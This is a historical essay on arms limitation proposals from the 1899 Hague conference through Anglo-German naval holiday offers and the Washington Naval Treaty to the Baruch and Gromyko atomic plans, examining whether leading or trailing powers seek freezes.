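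The delegates agreed unanimously to leave each country free to choose its own gunpowder, after a short argument by Captain William Crozier of the American army. He said a more powerful powder might burn at a lower temperature and so wear out guns more slowly. A ban on stronger powders might therefore force governments to spend more, the opposite of what Russia wanted. His chemistry was sound, although nobody had yet produced such a powder. He was making a mild lost-advantage objection, since the United States wanted to keep the benefit of future inventions.

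### At sea

Vice-Admiral Sir John Fisher, the British naval delegate, has a reputation for having come to The Hague to wreck the conference. He later claimed that Salisbury had chosen him to fight against peace. Anderson finds that the dates in this story do not fit, and argues that Fisher's conduct was less extreme than historians have supposed. Best writes that Fisher behaved impeccably in meetings, but said at parties, especially if Germans were present, that it was nonsense to talk of making war humane.

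In the meetings Fisher opposed a French motion against any radical change in naval guns and any increase in their calibre. He said that small nations depended on the quality of their weapons and would not want to restrict new inventions, that limits would harm "civilized nations" in wars against "savage peoples", and that nobody could supervise the limits. His concern for small nations was not very convincing, since Denmark, the Netherlands, Romania and Siam all voted for the motion. His point about colonial wars was plainly an objection to the largest empire losing an advantage. Supervision was a harder problem, because a navy could design a new gun long before any foreigner saw it on a ship.

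Scheine then proposed fixed maximums, including a calibre of 17 inches for naval guns and a thickness of 14 inches for armour. New British battleships carried 12-inch guns, so the calibre limit would have had no effect for years. A Romanian delegate, Colonel Coanda, pointed out that Scheine had limited the speed of shells but not their weight, so gunmakers could keep making heavier shells until they pierced the armour, which would stay the same. The conference rejected this motion too.

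Russia proposed a ban on submarines but abstained from the vote on it. Britain and Germany were willing to accept the ban if everyone agreed. Britain had the strongest battle fleet, so it was the most threatened by a cheap boat that could sink a battleship. France, which was ahead in building submarines, voted against the ban, as did the United States and several small states with coasts to defend.

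### What the conference adopted

After rejecting both drafts, the delegates adopted a non-binding resolution, proposed by the French delegate Léon Bourgeois, that limiting military spending was "extremely desirable" for the welfare of mankind. They also expressed non-binding wishes that governments would study the possibility of an agreement on forces and budgets, and that they would study new types of rifle and naval gun.

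The conference had more success with arbitration and the laws of war, and it adopted three declarations on particular weapons. The declarations bound only the states that accepted them, and only in wars among those states.

In the declaration on balloons, governments agreed not to drop projectiles or explosives from the air. Crozier persuaded the delegates to limit the ban to five years. He argued that balloons were then too inaccurate to be of much use, but that a better one might someday hit a decisive target and shorten a war. This moratorium shows how a time limit can satisfy a state that fears losing a future advantage.

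The declaration on gas prohibited projectiles whose only purpose was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. Captain Alfred Mahan, the American naval delegate and a famous writer on sea power, voted against it. He argued that no such shell was yet in practical use, and that people had once condemned firearms and torpedoes as cruel in the same way. He also saw no sense in objecting to gas while accepting torpedoes, which could drown hundreds of sailors at night. That last argument is hard to answer on grounds of cruelty alone, but it better supports banning more weapons than banning none. Mahan was objecting to the loss of an advantage, even though his country did not have the weapon.

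The declaration on bullets banned those that expand or flatten easily in the body. Here Britain did have something to lose, since it had made such bullets at Dum Dum, near Calcutta, and its delegates defended their use in colonial wars. Crozier offered an amendment against bullets that caused needlessly cruel wounds, without naming a particular design, but the delegates voted on the original text first. The British and Americans, who according to Best thought this unfair, voted against the declaration, and nearly everyone else voted for it.

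Most states gave up very little by agreeing to these bans. They had no bombing balloons or gas shells, and the ban on expanding bullets mainly affected Britain. They were much less willing to freeze the rifles and guns that their armies relied on.

### Russia buys its guns

In 1900, without waiting for another conference, Russia adopted a quick-firing 3-inch field gun from the Putilov works in St Petersburg, and two years later it adopted an improved model. It spent on artillery the money that Kuropatkin had hoped to save in 1898.

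The purchase is only weak evidence for Dillon's charge of deceit. Once the other powers had refused a freeze, Russia had no reason to stay behind, so buying the guns is about as consistent with an honest offer as with a deceitful one.

Russia was probably lucky that nobody voted for its freeze on field guns. A five-year ban on new types from the end of the conference in July 1899 would still have been in force when Japan attacked Port Arthur in February 1904. The Tsar sent Kuropatkin, who had suggested the freeze as war minister, to command the Russian army in Manchuria.

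## Britain's offers to limit naval building, 1906 to 1913

Between 1906 and 1913 British ministers offered several times to build fewer warships if other countries, above all Germany, did the same. These offers came from the leading naval power, and Germany, which was trying to narrow Britain's lead, refused them. George Goschen had made a similar offer before the race with Germany began, telling Parliament in March 1899 that Britain would cut its building plans if the other naval powers cut theirs.

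### The race after HMS Dreadnought

In December 1906 the Royal Navy completed HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship with ten heavy guns instead of the usual four. Its turbine engines made it faster than any older battleship, and an older ship had little chance against it. This hurt Britain as well as its rivals, because Britain had far more of the older ships than any other country. In the new class, called dreadnoughts, Britain's lead was only a year or two.

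Germany decided to compete. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the German Naval Office, had persuaded the Reichstag, the German parliament, to fix the size of the fleet in a Navy Law. In *England and the German Fleet*, an extract from his memoirs, Tirpitz (1920) claimed that the British expected dreadnoughts to be too large for Germany's canal between the Baltic and the North Sea. Germany enlarged the canal, and in 1908 it also shortened the service life of its large ships, which the law had set at 25 years, so that new dreadnoughts would replace them sooner.

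The table shows how many capital ships (battleships and battle cruisers) each government started, excluding those that British colonies paid for. The 1910 and 1911 figures are from Weapons and Warfare, a military history blog. The 1912 and 1913 figures are the programmes that the British government announced or expected in March 1912.

| Building year | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| 1908–09 | 2 | 4 |
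| 1909–10 | 8 | 4 |
| 1910–11 | 5 | 4 |
| 1911–12 | 5 | 4 |
| 1912–13 | 4 | 2 |
| 1913–14 | 5 | 3 |

In 1908 Germany started twice as many ships as Britain, and many people in Britain feared that Germany would catch up. The government ordered eight ships the next year, and Britain stayed ahead after that. Britain's naval budget rose by more than 40 per cent between 1908 and 1912, and Germany's nearly doubled, according to Maurer (2014).

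### Campbell-Bannerman and the second Hague Conference

In July 1906 Sir Henry Campbell-Bannerman's Liberal government dropped one of the four capital ships Britain had planned for that year. It then planned two for the next year, with a third only if the coming Hague conference reached no agreement on arms. A London committee of peers, lawyers and members of Parliament asked the government to go further and propose that all the powers reduce naval spending proportionally for five years or, failing that, freeze it for three.

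In March 1907 Campbell-Bannerman made his case in *The Nation*, a new Liberal weekly. He wrote that Britain had already reduced its spending and would go further if others were willing, and that other countries knew British sea power was no threat to them. German readers did not accept the last point, and they had reason to worry about the timing. Britain had by then finished or started seven capital ships of the new dreadnought type, and Germany had not started one. Campbell-Bannerman was discussing budgets rather than ships, but a budget freeze would have left Germany with little money for dreadnoughts, so its objection that a freeze would lock in Britain's lead was at its strongest that month.

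Prince Bülow, the German chancellor, replied in the Reichstag on 30 April that nobody had found a formula that suited the different positions of the powers. He said Germany would leave the discussion to governments that expected something from it.

The Second Hague Conference opened in June 1907. Hull (1908) explains in *The Two Hague Conferences and Their Contributions to International Law* that an association of members of parliament had asked President Theodore Roosevelt to call it in 1904, and that Roosevelt later let the Tsar issue the invitations. Wehberg writes that Britain and Russia both tried to have arms limits discussed, but German opposition defeated them. His account of Russia is doubtful, because Russia had left the subject out of its programme.

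On 17 August the British delegate, Sir Edward Fry, reported that yearly military spending by the European powers, the United States and Japan had risen from £251 million to £320 million since the first conference. He offered to send Britain's plans for new warships, with their cost, each year to any government that would do the same. He hoped this exchange might lead to agreed reductions. He then put a much weaker resolution to the vote, calling it "eminently desirable" that governments should resume their study of the question. Germany could vote for the resolution because it was not binding, and the delegates adopted it unanimously.

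In March 1911 Sir Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, again raised the idea of exchanging naval building plans with Germany. Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, who had replaced Bülow as chancellor in 1909, welcomed it because Germany's programme was already public in the Navy Law. For the same reason, the British would have learned little from the exchange, and it would not have slowed naval building.

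### The Haldane mission

In August 1908 the Kaiser bluntly refused any concession on the fleet. Bethmann was later willing to bargain, but he wanted Britain to recognise Europe's existing borders, including Germany's possession of Alsace-Lorraine, which it had taken from France in 1871. In return, Germany would recognise British superiority at sea. Britain refused because it had settled its colonial disputes with France in 1904 and did not want to lose French friendship.

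Albert Ballin, who ran a Hamburg shipping line, and Sir Ernest Cassel, a German-born London banker, revived the talks by arranging for Lord Haldane, the British war minister, to visit Berlin in February 1912. Haldane wanted Germany to give up a new navy bill, or at least slow it down. Bethmann wanted a promise of British neutrality and hoped for colonies too.

The two sides disagreed about how much the bill mattered. Tirpitz wanted three extra ships over twenty years, which the government reduced to two after the talks. In his memoirs he called the increase "entirely insubstantial". But the bill also kept three squadrons permanently in service instead of two, which gave Germany more ships ready to fight at short notice. The Germans gave Haldane a copy, and its contents shocked the British Admiralty (Langhorne 1971, *The Naval Question in Anglo-German Relations, 1912–1914*).

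The larger obstacle was the wording of the neutrality promise. *German Diplomacy*, a wartime newspaper summary of a semi-official German article, gives both versions. Germany proposed that if either country went to war, the other would observe "at least a benevolent neutrality" and try to keep the war from spreading. Britain offered to make no unprovoked attack on Germany and to refrain from an aggressive policy. The difference would have mattered most if Germany attacked France, because the German wording would have required Britain to stand aside and the British wording would have let it help the French.

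Historians disagree about how much Bethmann conceded. Langhorne writes that the Germans wanted only unconditional neutrality. *Anglo-german Relations Prior to the Great War*, a study of the mission, says that Bethmann dropped this demand and made neutrality depend on which side was the aggressor, and that Britain still refused. Even under the milder version, the two governments might have disagreed about who the aggressor was. On 18 March 1912 Bethmann rejected the last British wording as worthless for his purpose.

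### The naval holiday

On the same day, Winston Churchill, who had become minister for the navy five months earlier, proposed a different kind of bargain in the House of Commons. He said Britain would keep 60 per cent more dreadnoughts than Germany and would build two ships for every one that Germany added to its existing naval law. Then he suggested that both countries build nothing in 1913 and leave "a blank page in the book of misunderstanding". Germany would give up three ships and save between £6 million and £7 million, and Britain would give up five.

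Churchill's proposed naval holiday was a moratorium that needed no treaty. If Germany skipped a year's ships, Britain would skip its own. Churchill presented this as an advantage, since neither government would have to bargain or give up any freedom. But he promised to follow Germany only if no dangerous development elsewhere prevented it, and only he would judge what was dangerous.

Churchill repeated the offer on 26 March 1913, this time for 1914, when Britain planned to start four ships and Germany two. He said it was "no appeal of weakness, panting or lagging behind". In Manchester on 18 October, he said the proposal would save Britain £12 million and Germany £6 million over three years.

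The Kaiser had sent word in 1912 that such an arrangement was possible only between allies. In April 1913 Bethmann told the Reichstag that the idea showed how far relations had improved. But he said that all the great powers would have to join and that Germany would wait for concrete proposals. Privately, the Germans asked the British to stop mentioning it. In February 1914 Tirpitz complained that he knew of the Manchester offer only from the newspapers, and said Germany would reject it even if Britain made it officially.

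### Why Germany refused

Tirpitz and the Kaiser saw the British offers as attempts to stop the German fleet while it was still inferior. Tirpitz wrote in his memoirs that the British had never been serious about a naval agreement, and that they wanted to convince the German foreign ministry that the fleet caused all its troubles with Britain. The Kaiser took the offers as an insult and boasted of having shown the British that when they touched German armaments "they bite on granite". Bülow fits this pattern less well, because although he had refused to discuss limits in 1907, by 1908 he doubted that Germany could safely go on provoking Britain.

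The lock-in objection fits the holiday less well than it fits the 1907 article. If Britain had 32 dreadnoughts and Germany 20, which is Churchill's ratio, and they added four and two in a year, Britain's lead would grow from 12 ships to 14 and Germany's fleet would fall from 62.5 per cent of Britain's to 61. By either measure, a year's pause would have left Germany better off. Over the six years from 1912, Churchill expected Germany to start 14 ships and planned 25 for Britain, which would also have widened Britain's lead.

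Captain Erich von Müller, the German naval attaché in London, made a more detailed case against the holiday. He pointed out that the offer left British colonies free to go on paying for battleships. If three such ships had joined Britain's 32 in the example while Germany built none, the German fleet would have dropped to 57 per cent of the British one. Canada was considering a gift of three when Churchill spoke in March 1913, although its Senate rejected the plan two months later. Müller added that British shipyards had more orders than they could handle and that the navy was short of men, so a pause would give both time to catch up.

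Müller thought that Britain could not afford more than about 4.5 capital ships a year. German officers expected to build three a year again after 1917, which would bring their new construction to two-thirds of Britain's. If he was right, Germany was losing ground only for a few years, and Churchill wanted to stop the race before the trend turned. Müller's reports should be read with some caution, however, because in June 1913 Tirpitz's office told him to write that Churchill mainly wanted to delay the German fleet, since Britain could not keep its superiority in the long run. Müller's first letter about the conversation with Churchill did not include this claim.

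Tirpitz also had domestic reasons to refuse. The Navy Law protected his programme from yearly bargaining, and a government that had skipped one year of building could skip another. The Social Democrats, who opposed naval increases, had become the largest party in the Reichstag in 1912. Maurer quotes Tirpitz complaining in 1913 that Reichstag members were no longer so unfavourable to a naval holiday. Tirpitz also feared that a holiday would cause unemployment in the shipyards.

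In February 1913 Tirpitz told a Reichstag committee that a ratio of 16 British to 10 German was acceptable for the battle fleets. But he was counting squadrons, of which Britain planned eight and Germany five, while Churchill was counting dreadnoughts. A year later Tirpitz argued that Britain needed to start only three battleships a year to maintain its planned fleet of 65, but had started 24 in five years instead of 15. Churchill had already said that the ratio for new ships would have to rise as Britain's older battleships lost their value. Neither man turned the 16 to 10 ratio into a limit.

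A naval freeze had worked a few years earlier between Argentina and Chile, but they were willing to accept equality, which Britain was not offering Germany. In 1902, with British mediation, they agreed to give up the warships they were having built and to reduce their fleets until there was a "just balance" between them. For five years neither could add to its navy without 18 months' notice. Wehberg found that both kept the agreement, although other writers of the time thought it worthless because it was so easy to reverse.

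### What the British wanted

Churchill openly wanted to keep British supremacy. He told Parliament that the holiday would not change the relative strength of the navies, which was what the Germans objected to. But that doesn't mean he needed the holiday to stay ahead. He wrote to a newspaper editor in 1912 that steady building would "break these fellows' hearts in peace or their necks in war". He also said there was no danger of Germany overtaking Britain unless Britain chose to let it, according to Mental Floss' *World War I Centennial Gathering Fleets*, a popular history. These statements suggest he did not expect to lose the race, though a navy minister would hardly have admitted such a fear.

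Money was the more pressing concern. The Liberals were paying for old-age pensions, introduced in 1908, and national insurance, introduced in 1911, while naval spending rose by more than £18 million during their time in office. David Lloyd George, the finance minister, called the arms race "organised insanity" and pressed Churchill for cuts in the winter of 1913–14. Britain planned to build about twice as many ships as Germany, so it stood to save about twice as much from a naval holiday.

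Churchill also had to persuade his own party to vote for the ships. Lord Esher, an adviser on defence, thought the Manchester speech was "playing to the radical gallery". Churchill's letter of 20 May 1914 to Grey and Herbert Asquith, the prime minister, partly supports Esher's view. Churchill hoped to meet Tirpitz at a regatta in Kiel, and admitted that he did not expect agreement on the holiday. He still asked to put his points to Tirpitz, because of the strong feeling about naval spending and his difficulties at home. A German refusal would help him answer Liberals who thought he had not tried. Grey and Asquith did not let him go.

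Foreign Office officials wanted Churchill to stop proposing a naval holiday, so it was probably not a settled British plan to keep Germany down. Eyre Crowe considered any arms negotiation with Germany highly dangerous, and the ambassador in Berlin, Sir Edward Goschen, thought that a determined building programme would do more to discourage the Germans. Some evidence supports Goschen's view. *Britannia Victorious?* (Seligmann, 2024) describes reports by the British naval attaché in Berlin that Britain's resolve had weakened Tirpitz and his supporters after 1912. By the spring of 1914 Tirpitz thought that more ships would only help Churchill to stay ahead.

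### The claim about trailing powers

Britain made all of these offers, although it had more dreadnoughts than Germany throughout the period. Germany refused even a pause that would probably have helped it. The offers are therefore a counterexample to the simple claim that trailing powers propose freezes.

A wish to spend less explains Campbell-Bannerman's and Churchill's offers better than fear of Germany does. The naval balance was shifting against Britain in 1907, in the sense that Germany was about to start building dreadnoughts, which had reduced the value of Britain's older fleet. But Campbell-Bannerman was dropping ships from his own programme at the time, which he would hardly have done if he had feared for Britain's lead. Churchill's plans in 1912 and 1913 would have widened that lead for several years.

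Churchill's speeches are also weak evidence of what a leading power will accept, because he could make a public offer at little risk if he expected a refusal. The Haldane mission is a better test because the talks began in private and Britain was ready to give a written promise in return. In this case the British did fear the trend, since Germany was about to enlarge its fleet and Haldane had gone to Berlin to prevent it.

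## The Washington Conference of 1921 and 1922, a freeze that was signed

By 1921 Germany had lost its fleet, and Britain, the United States and Japan had the three strongest navies. They had fought on the same side in the First World War, but each was now planning a bigger fleet, largely because the others were.

### Three fleets

Britain had the most capital ships in service, but the United States was building the most. Congress had approved ten battleships and six battle cruisers in 1916, but shipyards had finished only one of the 16 by November 1921. The table draws on the proposal that President Warren Harding and his secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, made to the other powers (Harding and Hughes, 1921, in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*), except for the last column, which comes from a newspaper of the time in the New Zealand archive Papers Past.

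| Capital ships, thousands of tons | Finished | Being built or ordered | To scrap | To keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1,016 | 172 | 583 | 604 |
| United States | 728 | 618 | 846 | 501 |
| Japan | 460 | 289 | 449 | 300 |

If every country had finished these ships, the United States would have had 1,346,000 tons to Britain's 1,188,000. The American ships would have been newer, too. A writer cited by the newspaper calculated that by 1924 the United States would have eighteen capital ships built since the battle of Jutland in 1916, and Britain only one, HMS *Hood*.

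Japan was behind both the United States and Britain and was spending the most for its size. Its navy took nearly a third of the government's budget in 1921, against about an eighth in the United States and less than a tenth in Britain. Britain's share was low partly because interest on its war debt took up so much of the budget. *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (Goldstein and Maurer, 1994), a collection of essays, describes a British government that also faced revolts in Ireland and India and labour unrest at home, and was unlikely to find extra money for naval supremacy.

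### Hughes's proposal

Hughes opened the conference on 12 November 1921. He reminded the delegates that the Hague conferences of 1899 and 1907 had produced only resolutions on armaments, and said that the time for resolutions had passed. He then proposed four principles:

1. The powers would abandon all their programmes for building capital ships.
2. They would also scrap some of their older ships.
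3. The limits would reflect the existing strength of each navy.
4. Capital ship tonnage would be the measure of strength, and each navy's smaller warships would be in proportion to it.

He then named the ships each country would give up. The United States would scrap fifteen new ones, on which it had already spent more than $330 million. Britain would cancel four planned successors to the *Hood* and scrap nineteen older ships, some of which were already gone. Japan would give up seven new ships, including the *Mutsu*, which was nearly ready for service, along with ten older ones and eight that it had not begun. No country would start another capital ship for ten years, compared with the one-year pause Churchill had offered Germany. After that, they could replace aging ships with new ones of up to 35,000 tons, and each government would tell the others when it started a replacement.

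The plan combined a ten-year moratorium on building with a 5:5:3 ratio limit. The United States offered to destroy mostly new ships, while Britain offered mostly old ones.

### Why the Americans offered to stop

The United States had fewer finished ships than Britain and was about to overtake it, so a freeze should have looked unattractive. But its building program faced opposition in Congress. The historian Roger Dingman writes in an article for the U.S. Naval Institute that Senator William Borah of Idaho tried to stop battleship construction by cutting the navy's funding. Borah also introduced a resolution directing Harding to call an arms conference. Harding resisted, then gave way as public support for disarmament grew.

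Harding saw the proposal as a concession, but also as a way to get more ships if the Europeans refused. He wanted a plan drastic enough to convince the public that he was sincere, so that Congress would pay for them. He told Hughes that if the other powers would not agree, the answer would be "God damn you, it's a race!"

Nobody can know whether Congress would have paid to complete the programme. It might well have funded the ships that were already 60 to 80 per cent complete, but its later record suggests it would have dropped many of the others. When the navy wanted large cruisers in the mid-1920s, Congress authorised eight and at first funded only two. Hughes was probably trading a lead that existed mainly on paper. Laird and Packard made a similar calculation about missile defences in 1969.

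### Why Britain accepted equality

Before the war, Britain had insisted on a clear margin over its nearest naval rival, but by the summer of 1921 it had lowered its aim to the parity that Hughes would offer. According to a British speech of the 1920s in the EconBiz archive, the Imperial Conference of that year decided only that the navy must never be inferior to the strongest foreign one.

Arthur Balfour, who led the British delegation, accepted the plan in principle at the next session. The Spectator (1921) reported his warning that the Empire, unlike the United States, depended entirely on its sea communications. Britain led in ships afloat but was losing ground, so it had more to gain from a freeze than the Americans did. It gave up four ships it had not started, and in return the United States scrapped hulls already in the water or on the slipways.

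### Japan's demand for 70 per cent

Japanese naval planners had wanted a fleet 70 per cent as strong as America's since 1907. According to the historian Sadao Asada's chapter in Goldstein and Maurer, they believed that a fleet crossing an ocean to attack needed to be at least 50 per cent stronger than the defender. If Japan had seven ships for every ten American ones, the American fleet would be 43 per cent stronger, which was too little, but if Japan had six, it would be 67 per cent stronger, which was more than enough. The Japanese knew from intelligence reports that American planners used a similar rule. The rule was crude and left out submarines, aircraft and luck, but officers on both sides thought that ten percentage points could decide a war.

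Hughes replied that he was being generous. In a telegram to his ambassador in Tokyo, he said that existing strength was nearer 10 to 5 than 10 to 6 (U.S. State Department, *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)*). He counted unfinished ships in proportion to the work already done on them, which favored the country with the most ships under construction. On finished ships alone, Japan had 63 per cent of the American tonnage, or 68 per cent with the *Mutsu*. Counting every ship in the table lowers the figure to 56 per cent. The choice of which ships to count could therefore change Japan's percentage by more than the ten points separating the two governments' positions.

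Two unrelated admirals named Katō led the argument inside the Japanese delegation. Vice-Admiral Katō Kanji, its chief naval expert, objected that the Americans wanted to freeze the status quo and take away Japan's supremacy in its own waters. He said a sovereign state had a right to parity, so 70 per cent was already a concession. He also argued that Japan needed the larger fleet in peacetime because the United States could turn its industry to building warships as soon as a war began.

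He was right that the proposal would limit ships but not steelworks. Without a treaty, though, American industry could also outbuild Japan in peacetime, and Japan might not keep even 60 per cent.

Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister and head of the delegation, drew that conclusion. He had designed the programme of eight battleships and eight battle cruisers that Japan was now building, yet in 1919 he told a parliamentary committee that Japan was "simply not up to" competing with the United States. He thought the essence of national defence was avoiding war with America through diplomacy. When Katō Kanji secretly telegraphed his own views to the Naval General Staff, the minister already had the government's approval through a private channel, and Admiral Tōgō, the hero of the war with Russia, had also approved.

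### The telegrams and the islands

American codebreakers were meanwhile reading Japan's diplomatic telegrams. Herbert Yardley, who ran their small bureau, the Black Chamber, published the most important one in 1931. In that telegram, sent on 28 November 1921, Tokyo told its delegates to avoid a clash with the United States. They were to press for 70 per cent of American tonnage, then for 65, and to accept 60 only with a guarantee that defences in the Pacific would at least stay as they were.

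Hughes could therefore refuse 65 per cent without much fear that Japan would leave. However, the telegrams may have mattered less than their fame suggests. Dingman says they confirmed what newspapers were already reporting from Tokyo. In mid-November the press had also quoted Katō Tomosaburō as wanting a proportion only "slightly greater than 60 percent", and he soon stated his terms himself.

In private talks with Balfour and Hughes at the beginning of December, Katō said he still believed that Japan was entitled to 70 per cent, but asked how he could justify 60 to his own people. Pell's *Memorandum of Conversation* records the minutes as an American diplomat later read them out. Katō said it would help if the United States agreed not to add to its fortifications or naval bases in Guam, the Philippines and Hawaii. In return, Japan would leave Formosa (now Taiwan) and some smaller islands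 unfortified. Hughes would consider this only as part of a wider settlement, in which Japan accepted the ratio and joined a treaty with the United States, Britain and France on respecting each other's Pacific islands. That treaty replaced Japan's alliance with Britain, which the Americans distrusted. The final ban on new fortifications did not cover Hawaii or Singapore.

The ban partly made up for Japan's lower ratio. At 10 to 6, an American fleet would set out 67 per cent stronger than the Japanese one. If it had to leave one ship in ten behind because it had no dockyard closer to Japan than Hawaii, it would arrive 50 per cent stronger, the minimum advantage both navies thought an attacker needed.

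The Americans gave up little they were likely to use. At the 1936 meeting where the diplomat read out the minutes, Admiral William Standley, the head of the navy, said that the United States had held the Philippines for 38 years without fortifying them.

In Tokyo the government had taken the question away from the naval experts. Warren reported in *The Ambassador in Japan (Warren) to the Secretary of State* that Foreign Minister Uchida had told the Emperor's advisers that Britain, the United States and France would stand together, and that Japan must not be isolated. Japan kept the *Mutsu*, and in exchange the Americans finished two more of their new battleships and Britain built two. The powers signed the treaty on 6 February 1922. It eventually allowed Britain and the United States 525,000 tons of capital ships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each.

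### Why it succeeded when the Hague proposal failed

Battleships were much easier to limit than armies. They took years to build, in yards that foreign attachés could watch, and tonnage gave negotiators a common unit. Fewer governments had to agree than in 1899, and the German and Austro-Hungarian fleets were largely gone. At Washington five powers negotiated the limits on ships, and three of them settled the main ratio.

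Hughes also made a better offer than Russia had in 1899. Captain Scheine's naval draft had left Russia room to spend more, whereas Hughes began by listing the American ships he would scrap. Muraviev had kept political disputes out of the Hague programme, but Hughes put the Pacific on the agenda because he thought that settling quarrels there would support the naval agreement. This also gave Katō Tomosaburō a result he could present in Japan.

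Money was probably the most important difference. Germany could afford to keep arming in 1899, but in 1921 all three naval powers were in a slump or just emerging from one, and none could count on the money to finish its programme. The later naval conferences give this explanation some support. The same three navies failed to agree at Geneva in 1927, a prosperous year, but succeeded in London in 1930, after the stock market crash, when governments wanted to cut spending. The talks failed again in 1935, when many politicians believed that spending on warships would help end the Depression. However, four conferences are a small sample, and Japanese politics had also changed greatly by the last one.

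### Cruisers and Japan's withdrawal

Hughes had wanted to limit smaller warships in the same proportions. But France would not accept a low limit on submarines, and Britain then refused any limit on the ships that hunted them. The treaty capped cruisers at 10,000 tons and their guns at 8 inches but did not limit how many could be built, so the navies competed in cruisers instead. Japan also built large submarines to wear down an American fleet on its way across the Pacific. At Geneva the British, who had long trade routes to protect, wanted 70 cruisers. The Americans had fewer bases and preferred large, long-range ships. The British and Americans quarrelled so badly that the conference barely discussed Japan's demand for 70 per cent.

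The London treaty allowed Japan 69.75 per cent of the American tonnage in smaller warships overall, but only about 60 per cent in heavy cruisers. The Americans agreed to finish their heavy cruisers slowly, which would leave Japan with 72 per cent in that class in 1935 and a falling share after that. The delay helped the Japanese government accept the treaty, and it also meant that Japan's position would be strongest just as the limits came up for renewal.

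By then the Japanese officers who had supported the limits were losing control of the navy. Asada (1993), in *The Revolt against the Washington Treaty*, traces officers' growing opposition to Navy Ministry policy, particularly on the Naval General Staff. Personnel cuts had added to the resentment, and the Naval Academy's entering class of 1922 was less than a fifth the size of the one before. Katō Tomosaburō died in 1923, the year a new defence policy named the United States as Japan's main enemy and treated a clash as inevitable. Katō Kanji, head of the Naval General Staff by 1930, fought the London treaty and lost. A nationalist shot Hamaguchi Osachi, the prime minister who had pushed the treaty through, and Katō Kanji's allies gradually forced its supporters out of positions of influence.

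On 29 December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty, a step that left it free to build without treaty limits from the end of 1936. At the next London conference it demanded the same upper limit for the American, British and Japanese navies. The Americans answered that equal fleets would make Japan superior, because the countries differed in their needs and vulnerability (statement reproduced on the ibiblio site). The Japanese delegates walked out on 15 January 1936.

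Japan then began building the *Yamato*, the heaviest battleship ever launched. In July 1940 Congress, which had been reluctant to pay for ships in the 1920s, voted to enlarge the American navy by about 70 per cent.

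## Soviet offers to ban atomic weapons and stop nuclear tests, 1946 to 1963

The Soviet Union made sweeping disarmament offers long before the atomic bomb existed, and other governments rarely believed them. On 30 November 1927 Maxim Litvinov, the deputy foreign minister, told a League of Nations commission in Geneva that his country would abolish all its armed forces within a year, or over four years if others preferred, provided that everyone did the same. According to the text of his speech on the Marxists Internet Archive, he predicted that critics would call the plan propaganda, and answered that he was making propaganda for peace. Officials in Washington saw "a mere gesture", according to a press dispatch in Papers Past's *British Policy*. When the commission debated the plan in March 1928, it was supported almost alone by Turkey and Germany, which had already had to disarm after the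 war and would have gained if its neighbours did too. Litvinov then offered a smaller scheme, in which states with more than 200,000 soldiers would cut their armies by half, those with more than 40,000 by a third, and the rest by a quarter. *Time* magazine pointed out that this would not have changed the great powers' relative strength, but reported that American and British delegates were privately telling reporters the Soviets had offered it "in bad faith". Litvinov had given them some reason to think so, since he began his 1927 speech by saying that nobody could count on removing the causes of war under capitalism.

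### Two plans for the atomic bomb

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. On 14 June Bernard Baruch, the financier who represented it on the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, offered to give them up. Summerscales (2026), in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, calls this the first formal American proposal for international control of nuclear energy. Baruch wanted an international authority to own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, starting with uranium. The authority would license and inspect all other nuclear activities, and it alone would do research on atomic explosives.

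In his speech *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Bernard Baruch made American disarmament the last step. Once governments had agreed on a control system, put it into operation and set punishments for violations, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had. Under the plan, no great power could use its Security Council veto to protect a violator. Baruch said a country needed "more than words to reassure it" before giving up "winning weapons".

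Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed a convention that started with disarmament, the last step in Baruch's plan. Governments would promise not to make or use atomic weapons and would destroy all existing stocks within three months of ratification, according to an American government chronology in a Marshall Islands archive run by ICAAD, a human rights group. The Soviet Union also insisted on keeping its veto over any control system.

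| | Baruch's plan | Gromyko's draft |
|---|---|---|
| First step | International authority takes control of uranium and atomic plants | All countries ban atomic weapons |
| American bombs | Given up once the controls work | Destroyed within three months |
| Violations | Punishment that no veto can stop | Each state punishes offenders on its own territory |

The order of steps in Baruch's plan protected the American lead until the last one. In the early stages the authority would survey the world's uranium, including Soviet deposits, and take over any plant that could make material for bombs. The United States could keep adding to its stock during this time, because its promise to stop took effect only when the controls worked. If the process broke down halfway, the Soviets would have opened their mines and handed over their plants, while the Americans would still have their bombs. Baruch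 wanted a charter to fix the stages in advance, but the United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were "adequate", and it would have had a large say in what that meant.

The order of steps Gromyko proposed would have removed the American lead at the start. The United States would have destroyed the world's only atomic bombs, while the Soviet Union had none to destroy. If both countries had kept the agreement, neither would have had bombs, although the Americans would still have known how to build them. If the Soviet Union had cheated, it could have become the only nuclear power, and without inspectors nobody might have found out until it tested a bomb. The Dutch delegate, van Kleffens, replied to Gromyko with a list of earlier weapon bans that states had broken, according to Papers Past's *Soviet's Proposal*. Gromyko also fairly asked why any country should go on stockpiling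 atomic weapons if all agreed that atomic energy was for peaceful use.

In August 1945, ten months before Gromyko spoke, Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and he kept it going throughout the talks. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on telegrams from Stalin's files, describes how the Soviet position changed in autumn 1946. In October one of the delegation's scientific advisers, Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, warned that the Soviet case was weak because it seemed to reject any form of checking. Stalin then told an American journalist that "strict international control was necessary". In November he approved a proposal by his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, for permanent inspection bodies. But Molotov placed these bodies within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto, so he was probably trying more to improve Soviet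 propaganda than to make a concession.

Gromyko said some forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin understood President Truman would not give up atomic weapons either. If so, Stalin had nothing to lose by offering the Soviet draft, because he expected the Americans to refuse.

Both sides expected the American monopoly to end. Baruch said that another country might need several years to build a bomb, and Gromyko said that the secret could not belong to one country indefinitely, as Papers Past's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy* reported. The United States was ahead but expected its lead to shrink, which gave it a motive to establish inspection while it still had something to trade. The Soviet Union was behind but catching up, so it had little reason to accept terms that stopped its programme first. Molotov made the lock-in objection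 at the General Assembly, where he said that the Baruch Plan was a device to preserve the American monopoly.

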